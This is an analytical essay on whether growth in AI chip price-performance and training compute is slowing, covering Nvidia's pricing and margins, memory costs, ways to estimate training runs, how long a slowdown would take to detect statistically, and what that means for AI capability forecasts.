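Real output figures can still be accurate in these conditions. If revenue is 4.69 times as high and the price index 4.5 times as high, dividing revenue by the price index correctly gives real growth of about 4 percent. But inferring productivity from the price itself works only if prices follow costs, and in a shortage they don't.

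The price increases raise costs for companies building AI data centers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and forecasts 68 percent in 2027. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) points out that official US data have no separate category for AI investment. The Bureau's hedonic model covers desktop processors, not AI chips. An increase in the broad semiconductor index is therefore weak evidence that AI chips are improving more slowly.

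TrendForce expects DRAM prices to keep rising through most of 2027, but by no more than 5 percent a quarter in the second half (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). When supply eventually catches up, falling prices could be mistaken for faster innovation. If prices fell from 4.5 times their old level back to that level over two years, they would drop 53 percent a year. That is faster than microprocessor prices fell on Byrne and colleagues' index, and it would require no technical progress.

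## Can transistor trends foretell the cost of AI computing?

Official price indexes don't cover the specialized chips that train AI models, but Epoch AI has estimated how much performance these chips deliver per dollar. It adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides the total by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Transistor density has recently grown much more slowly.

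Performance here means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both, so switching to less precise numbers doesn't raise price-performance by itself.

### A false alarm in mid-2024

Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The averages below combine Epoch AI's figures for individual chips, with Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

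| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Spending on H100 and H200 (%) | Spending on Blackwell (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 48 | 0 |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 86 | 0 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 70 | 0 |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 51 | 20 |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 14 | 60 |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 1 | 79 |

For the six quarters up to mid-2024, the fitted trend in performance per dollar has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −4 to 19 percent a year. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, performance per dollar had doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32 percent a year, which is above that whole interval. An observer with these data could therefore have announced a statistically significant slowdown a few months before the fastest growth in the series began.

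The test goes wrong because AI chips, like process nodes, improve in jumps, and buyers were mostly reordering the same chip. In mid-2024, 10 percent of spending also went to the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without it, performance per dollar would have grown about 12 percent a year between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, instead of 5. Nvidia's product plans were a better guide than the trend, since the company had already announced Blackwell in March 2024.

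Someone who looked only at the next eighteen months would have made the opposite mistake and concluded that price-performance now doubles almost every year. But by the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell had taken over most spending and the average rose only about 2 percent, so another apparent stall could easily follow. The average rate of 49 percent also spans only one full change of generation, so it is weak evidence that price-performance is improving faster than its older rate of 32 percent, even though the confidence interval excludes 32.

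### Where the speed came from

Better manufacturing explains only a small part of the improvement in AI chips. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist Dally (2024) split a 5,000-fold rise in peak single-chip speed between 2012 and 2024 into five factors. The factors multiply, so the shares below are logarithmic.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the gain (%) | Room left |
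| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less precise numbers | 32 | 41 | Two more halvings at most |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 30 | Little |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 13 | Continues slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 8 | Little, unless models contain more zeros |
| Larger total chip area | 2 | 8 | Continues, at extra cost |

A threefold gain in twelve years is about 10 percent a year, close to the recent growth rate of transistor density, but the chips as a whole doubled in speed every year.

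Using less precise numbers helped most. In 2012 the chips calculated with 32-bit numbers, and the latest can use 4-bit ones. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are much smaller and use much less energy, so more of them fit on a chip. Epoch AI judges that chipmakers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. The length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before reaching one bit, and even 2-bit numbers may be too coarse for training.

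Matrix instructions reduce the energy per calculation that a chip uses to fetch and decode instructions. In Dally's example, this overhead uses 20 times as much energy as a single multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, which spreads the overhead over many calculations and cuts it to between 16 and 22 percent of the energy used for arithmetic. Eliminating the rest would save less than a fifth of the total energy, so designers can't repeat this gain.

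Skipping zeros, which engineers call sparsity, doubles the peak speed only if half of the numbers in a matrix are zero and the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Matrices often don't meet these conditions, so the doubled figure overstates the gain in ordinary use.

The split probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because denser transistors made room for the matrix units. The figures are also rounded and come from the company that sells the chips. Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement, but gives no date.

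### Two generations compared

The last two generations of Nvidia's AI chips got faster in different ways. The A100 came out in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, in 2024.

| Increase (factor) | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed per die, same number format | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| Number of large dies | 1 | 2 |
| Narrower floating-point format | 2 (16 to 8 bits) | 2 (8 to 4 bits) |
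| Peak speed, all three combined | 6.4 | 5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The H100 was much faster per die than its predecessor, partly because of a new process node, though it also drew 700 watts instead of 400. The B200 uses an improved version of the H100's process, but most of its extra speed comes from joining two dies of nearly the maximum size and from using 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) credits manufacturing with a factor of 2.5 up to the H100, compared with 3 up to the B200, so the newer process added only about 20 percent.

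The H100 was the bigger advance in silicon, but it brought buyers the smaller gain in performance per dollar. In early 2023 it offered just 27 percent more performance per dollar than the A100, which means Nvidia was charging about 2.5 times as much for it. The GB200, a version of the B200 that Nvidia sells together with its own processors, offered 2.1 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 had a year earlier.

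### The seller's margin

Profit margins explain much of this reversal. According to Tom's Hardware, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated that the H100 cost about $3,100 to make and the B200 about $6,000. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts Nvidia's margin on the B200 at about 80 percent, which implies a price of $32,000. In the same number format, the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and costs about twice as much to make, so production cost per operation fell by only about a fifth.

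The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, nearly ten times its estimated production cost. The B200's price is about five times its production cost. On these figures, the lower markup accounts for more than three quarters of the gain in performance per dollar between the two chips, again on a logarithmic scale.

The share of the gain that comes from the lower markup is very uncertain. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the H100's margin at more than 85 percent. If it was exactly 85 percent, the chip cost $4,500 to make and the share is only about a third. Nvidia also sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins, as Epoch AI points out.

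Margins can't fall forever. If Nvidia gave up its 80 percent margin, its chips would cost one-fifth as much, a gain equal to about four years of price-performance growth at 49 percent a year. Google and Amazon already get some of this benefit, because they design their own chips and pay only their manufacturing partners. At that cost, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A shift in spending toward such chips would raise average price-performance without any new technology.

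Prices can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that the cost of renting an H100 had risen 40 percent as demand surged. A shortage caused the increase, as it did with ordinary memory, and a dollar spent renting the same chip then bought 29 percent less computing.

### Memory

A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. Between the A100 and the H100, speed in the same number format grew about twice as much as memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the chip. The B200 stopped that gap from widening by raising bandwidth to 8 terabytes per second, from the H100's 3. Users benefit from this improvement, but peak operations per second don't reflect it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Those figures are for running trained models,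 so the effect on training may be smaller.

Bandwidth can keep rising if manufacturers add more and faster memory, but that is expensive. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while the logic dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent. Halving the cost of a B200's logic would therefore lower its production cost by about 7 percent. If Nvidia passed on the saving, the chip's price would fall by at most 1.5 percent.

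Denser transistors help mainly by making each die faster. The largest AI dies are close to the reticle limit, so making one faster requires denser transistors, a better design or more power. Chipmakers can instead put more dies in each chip, but each die costs about as much as the last, so adding dies raises speed per chip far more than speed per dollar.

Transistor density is a poor guide to the price of AI computing over a few years. Nvidia's pricing and the timing of its product launches have mattered more.

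### How much of a hardware slowdown would reach training compute?

Rising budgets can mask a hardware slowdown, and recent growth rates show by how much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training cost at 3.5 times a year. Multiplying by the growth of price-performance gives

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

which is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that it reports for frontier language models. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance supplies only about a quarter of the total.

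| Growth of price-performance (% a year) | Growth of training compute, spending up 3.5 times a year | Same, spending flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49 | 5.2-fold | 1.49-fold |
| 24.5 | 4.4-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 0 | 3.5-fold | none |

If price-performance stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would double every 6.6 months instead of every 5. If the growth rate of price-performance halved, compute would double every 5.7 months. After one year, compute would be 33 percent below its previous trend in the first case and 16 percent below in the second.

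The close match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because the estimates cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020, the price-performance trend starts in 2023, and the cost figure has no stated starting year. With the older price-performance rate of 32 percent, the product would be 4.6. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the cost of the largest models doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8-fold a year. With that cost growth, the product would be 4.2, even with price-performance growth of 49 percent.

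A different breakdown gives hardware a similar share. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the speed of the chips used in training rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. Training compute grew 4.17-fold a year. The three factors multiply to 3.65 because data on some of them are missing for many models. If chips had not become faster but everything else had grown as it did, compute would still have grown about threefold a year.

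Longer training runs contributed more than faster chips in this breakdown, and they are a temporary source of growth. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. If training runs stopped getting longer, the 4.17-fold growth would fall to 2.7-fold, even with chips improving at the same rate.

All of these calculations assume that spending doesn't react to hardware, but it probably would. A developer trying to keep up with rivals might spend more to make up for stagnant chips, which would hide the slowdown even more. Investors might instead cut budgets because each dollar bought less computing than they expected, and then growth in training compute would slow by more than the table shows.

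### When budgets stop growing so fast

Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long, and hardware will matter more once that growth slows. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) projects the cost of future training systems. A system with 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the Blackwell system planned for 2026 would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs kept rising at that rate, 2.35-fold a year, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion just about plausible, but $770 billion out of reach unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then.

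Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the supply side. Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the industry's for a few years if they take a larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, quadrupling it every year would require total investment in AI hardware and data centers, perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

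Spending could slow before money runs out, because bigger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

There is little sign yet that financing is limiting AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised to build computing systems and data centers for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. Suppliers that benefited from the project guaranteed much of the debt. Anthropic's spending on computing is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This is good evidence about the next year or two, but not about budgets ten times as large.

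Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov estimates improves 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of training systems should increase about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 if the $140 billion systems get built. With flat budgets, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years at Nesov's rate, or about 42 years if price-performance improved 20 percent a year instead of 40.

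A commenter on the essay objected that Nvidia's margins would shrink once demand growth slowed, and that factories would keep producing more chips each year. The commenter estimated growth of about 1.56-fold a year, from 1.2-fold better chips and 1.3-fold higher production. Nesov replied that eliminating the avoidable margins would save less than three of the 22 years. This is a good answer on margins, which can fall only once, but production could keep growing for longer if prices fell enough for developers to afford the extra chips.

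Transistor trends should become more informative in such a period, because several of the gains that have outpaced them are running out. If manufacturing progress were the only gain left, at the 10 percent a year implied by Dally's figures, a 2,000-fold increase on a fixed budget would take about 83 years. That case is extreme because designers will probably find other improvements, but price-performance can keep growing at today's rate only if they keep finding them.

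## Can a change in the growth of training compute be seen?

The obvious alternative to tracking transistors and prices is to track training compute itself. Developers rarely publish it, so most figures are outside estimates, including Epoch AI's of fivefold yearly growth since 2020. How soon a change in that growth could be detected depends on how many models the data cover and how accurate each estimate is.

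### Two ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first starts from the size of the model and its training data. A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token, or piece of text, takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

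Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count in this calculation.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × training time × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. For example, OpenAI said it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. OpenAI didn't report the number format or the utilization. Assuming 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization, Epoch AI's researchers estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. At 50 percent utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². They prefer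 the first method when they have the data because it doesn't require guessing the utilization.

If a company discloses too little for either method, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. They fit a curve to models with known training compute, then use it to find how much compute a given score normally takes. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Such estimates are nearly useless for detecting a slowdown in compute growth, because if better algorithms keep raising scores after compute stops growing, the estimates will keep rising.

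Each entry in the database has a confidence rating. The last column converts the error into months of growth at five times a year.

| Rating | 90 percent range, either way | Equivalent growth (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 8 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 17 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 26 |

The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports. Its uncertainty range, taken literally, extends above the largest known training run, so the range is probably too wide in this case. But even an error of a factor of three in a single model's estimate could hide most of a year's growth.

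### Fewer disclosures

Only 44 of the 70 notable models released in 2023 had a compute estimate, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Leading developers have also published fewer training details in recent years. In May 2026, Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The fivefold trend on its November 2026 dashboard is therefore good evidence for 2020 to early 2025 but much weaker for the past year and a half.

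Missing data can produce a false slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, five years after GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ operations. The record grew 4.3-fold a year between those two models. Measured to November 2026, with no larger run on record, the growth rate drops to 3.2-fold a year. An outsider can't tell whether developers stopped doing larger runs or stopped disclosing them.

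### The apparent slowdown around 2018

Growth in training compute has probably slowed once before. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* examined models released between 2010 and May 2024 that were among the ten largest when they came out. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but a trend with a slowdown fit the data much better than a constant growth rate. In the paper's preferred model of the slowdown, growth fell to 4.2-fold a year around 2018.

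The date is uncertain even with six years of hindsight, with an 80 percent confidence interval from October 2016 to August 2019. The estimated size of the slowdown depends on whether the analysis includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two models that learned to play the board game Go and used most of their compute to simulate games. The main analysis excludes them as unusual. Including them lowers the later growth rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold.

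The cause is uncertain too. Researchers may have been using far less computing power than they could easily get, which let them scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters of chips and growth slowed. Language models followed a similar pattern a little later. Their training compute grew very quickly until about 2020, when it caught up with that of the largest models of other kinds, and then grew about fivefold a year.

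Epoch AI summarized all this as growth of four to five times a year. In hindsight, that rate fits well. Starting from GPT-3, it implies between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest model of March 2023, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. But someone who had only the data from before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models in general and 6.9 times a year for the largest ones. Over three years, forecasts based on those two rates differ by a factor of ten.

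### How many months would it take to detect a halving?

Suppose that growth falls from 5 to 2.5 times a year. Training compute would then double about every nine months instead of every five.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* provides realistic inputs. It fitted a trend to the training compute of 42 models released since 2020 (about eight a year), each among the five largest when it was released. The trend accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. If the release dates were evenly spaced, a model's compute typically differed from the trend by a factor of about 2.1.

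The example assumes that eight models a year keep appearing, that their scatter stays the same, that their errors are independent, and that the growth rate changes suddenly without a jump in the level of compute. As for productivity earlier, the standard of proof is a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change.

Productivity growth is noisy from year to year, so an economist can only average over more years. The errors in training compute affect its level instead, and a fall in growth opens a gap below the old trend that keeps widening. New models would be a factor of 2 below that trend after one year and a factor of 4 below after two. If the old trend and the date of the change are known, the number of years T needed to detect it satisfies

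T³ = 3 × 7.84 × σ² / (r × d²)

where r is the number of models a year, σ is the scatter and d is the fall in yearly growth. Both σ and d are in powers of ten: a factor of 2.1 is 0.32, and a factor of 2 is 0.30. The result is 1.5 years, or 18 months. A forecaster who has to estimate the old trend from 42 models needs 25 months, and one who doesn't know when growth changed needs about 34.

| Models a year after the change (assumed) | Their scatter (assumed) | Trend and date known (months) | Trend estimated (months) | Date also unknown (months) |
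| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Factor of 2.1 | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| 3 | Factor of 2.1 | 25 | 32 | 44 |
| 8 | Factor of 4 | 27 | 34 | 47 |
| 3 | Factor of 4 | 38 | 45 | 60 |

The lower rows may be closer to current conditions, because developers now disclose less. Three a year is also the historical median for new models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute.

Real data support the longer waits. Epoch AI used only the 27 months from February 2022 to May 2024 to estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4-fold a year. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, which includes both 2.5 and 5. Notable models vary more in size than the largest ones, so detecting a change in their growth is harder than in the example.

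The researchers' method of selecting models could lengthen the wait further. A model enters the sample only if it is among the five largest released so far. If growth slowed, many new models would be too small to qualify, and the few that qualified would be unusually large for their time.

These waits begin only when the change reaches released models. Nvidia's H100 was available in September 2022, but Epoch AI's projections of model counts use July 2023 as its starting date, to allow time to train and publish models on it. That adds about ten months before a change in chips shows up in models.

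### Chip sales

Data on chips arrive earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how much computing power chipmakers deliver each quarter, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI splits the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price, according to its *Methodology*. Most of the estimates have a 90 percent range of about a factor of 1.5 either way, compared with a factor of 3 for even the best-rated estimates of training runs.

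The computing power of chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success sharply increased demand for H100s, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, a January 2026 summary of Epoch AI's data, reports average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the unusually fast growth of 2023.

By the formula, a further halving of growth, from 2.5 to 1.25 times a year, should take about nine months to detect, assuming four figures a year and 20 percent scatter around a known trend. But sales rise and fall with each generation of chips, so the scatter isn't random. Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not contributed to the company's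 reported sales by July 2026. The computing power of the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A slowdown at Nvidia alone would therefore be poor evidence of one across the industry.

It also matters whether one looks at sales or at all the chips in use, because total computing power keeps growing long after sales level off. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stopped growing, the total would still rise about 1.9-fold in the following year.

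### Construction, spending and power

Data center construction gives still more warning, because a site with a gigawatt of power takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes how its researchers track construction with satellite images and permits. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. The current record is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. At the same pace, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, which is due to be one of the largest sites by then, should have 3.7 million.

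If no other site passes Hyperion, the record will have grown about 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Builders would probably already have started on a site that could reach 6 million by that date, so the absence of such a site would be an early sign of a slowdown. But it would be a weak sign for training compute, because developers can spread a run over several sites, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

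Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is unusually regular. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in February 2026 its researchers projected these companies would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they invested $156.1 billion. This spending has grown about 70 percent a year. Combined with a 49 percent annual gain in performance per dollar, that would multiply the computing power bought by 2.5 each year, the same as the growth in chip sales. A large shortfall in spending should therefore stand out within a few quarters. But the totals also include leases and power contracts for future years, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. Higher memory prices can also raise spending without adding computing power.

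Power capacity is harder to inflate. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so its total compute roughly quadrupled each year. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of 2027, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. That would be a modest slowdown, announced well in advance, but companies sometimes miss their targets.

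### Taking a larger share of the chips

Growth in training compute need not slow as soon as growth in total computing power does. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, so for training compute to grow fivefold a year, the computing power in use at any moment must grow about 3.6-fold. Chip sales are growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs can keep growing faster than the industry only by using a larger share of its chips.

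Some of that share can come from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they had 20 percent and their computing power grew faster than the world's total, raising their share by a third each year, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

The rest can come from the developers' own research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of training released models with total spending on computing for research and development. Training released models took up about 10 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The two Chinese companies had disclosed their spending when they went public. All three companies spent most of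 the money on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

Suppose a developer's total research compute grows 2.5-fold a year while its largest training run grows fivefold. If the run uses 10 percent of the total now, it will use 20 percent after one year, 40 percent after two and 80 percent after three. Training compute could therefore stay on trend for up to three years after total compute had slowed, and then its growth would have to fall to 2.5-fold a year. The limit would come sooner in practice, because developers also need compute for experiments to decide what to train. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could maintain fivefold growth for another one to two years by reallocating their chips.

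### Reasons to expect a bend

The nine-month limit on useful training time is a fairly predictable cause of slower growth, because it doesn't depend on budgets. It arises because long runs commit a developer to old methods. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that must finish on a given date starts with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). What the run achieves is proportional to

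L × e^(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses improvements of 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. That makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months. With the uncertainty in both rates, the range is 6 to 14 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, though the 90 percent confidence interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

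If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. With eight models a year and the same scatter as before, detecting this fall would take 29 months if the old trend and the date of the change were known, and four and a half years if the trend had to be estimated from 42 models. A slowdown in May 2027 might therefore not be statistically detectable in released models until late 2029 or late 2031. Slower progress in algorithms would raise the limit on run length, encouraging longer runs and more training compute. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best length would rise to about 12 months.

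Construction is another constraint. The 2025 analysis of lead times lists what a developer has to wait for at each level of investment.

| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Lead time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 |
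| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 |

Investors are likely to expand in steps and wait to see the returns on each step before they pay for the next, so longer steps mean longer waits. The argument is plausible, but spending has so far grown faster than the analysis assumed. The analysis used a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year for OpenAI's computing budget, and the company has since committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total.

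Financing could become a limit at about the same time. The largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on AI investment. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, forecasts that compute for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, will grow only 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, about 2.2-fold a year.

Such forecasts have been premature before. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expected a slowdown in computing growth to push researchers toward more efficient and specialized methods. Developers found more efficient methods but also kept increasing training compute.

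### When the headline figure misleads

GPT-5 shows how training compute can fall for reasons unrelated to chips or money. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then improves its answers, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

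In the essay's example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so total training compute falls by a factor of nine. OpenAI's spending on research computing nevertheless rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

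The choice of models can change the measured growth rate even more. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, which implies growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. Compute for the largest models grew fivefold a year over the same period. Both rates are accurate, because the largest models were often not the best. A forecaster tracking only the best models would therefore have seen a severe slowdown that did not appear in the largest ones.

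The growth of reinforcement learning also distorts the trend in total training compute. Suppose that pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1. If post-training grows tenfold, the total looks nearly flat, rising from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase makes it jump to 200. At one estimated pace, tenfold every four months, both increases would take eight months.

The same chips also perform fewer operations in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model spends much of its time generating answers. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, moving a cluster from pre-training to reinforcement learning halves its measured training compute, although it costs the same to run. It is also unclear whether a model's total should include the compute used for a larger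 model that wrote its training data.

Training models and running them for customers compete for the same chips. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development in 2025 and half to run its finished models. Research had a larger share in 2024. If a developer's total computing power tripled in a year while the research share fell from half to a third, research computing would only double. Growth in training compute could therefore slow sharply while chip sales, construction and spending all stayed on trend.

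## How much would a compute slowdown change AI forecasts, and would it be noticed in time?

Early AI forecasts extrapolated hardware prices. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to match the human brain and predicted that cheap machines would have that much in the 2020s. In such a forecast, slower chip progress directly delays the predicted date.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy also accounted for spending and algorithms. It estimated how much training compute a transformative AI model might need, then projected when a developer could afford it. The report assumed that hardware price-performance would double about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending would rise until it reached a limit set by the size of the economy. Its median forecast was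 around 2050. Once spending reached its limit, hardware and algorithms would contribute about equally to further progress. If the model still needed a thousand times more compute than a developer could afford, closing that gap would take about 12 years, or 25 if hardware stopped improving.

More recent forecasts usually start from growth in training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers could train the largest models of 2030 with roughly 3,000 times as much compute if growth stays at fivefold a year. Five years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would provide only about 100 times as much. It is harder to estimate how that difference would affect capability.

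### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for METR's time horizon. Their model starts with

time horizon = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and F is an unknown function. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. In terms of growth rates,

horizon growth = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

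where s is the percentage by which 1 percent more training compute lengthens the horizon.

A second equation describes where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which takes compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last:

growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute used for experiments. Bloom and colleagues used much the same model for chips, with researchers in place of compute. A can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

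growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If E stops growing, A^β keeps rising and algorithmic progress gradually fades. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of a developer's research compute, the equations combine into

horizon growth = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are fixed, s must have been constant too. If s stays constant, growth in the time horizon will remain proportional to growth in compute.

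In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.45 for s and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, its historical rate, when research compute quadruples every year. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays close to its trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterward. AI agents would reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. A slowdown in chip price-performance would lengthen both delays.

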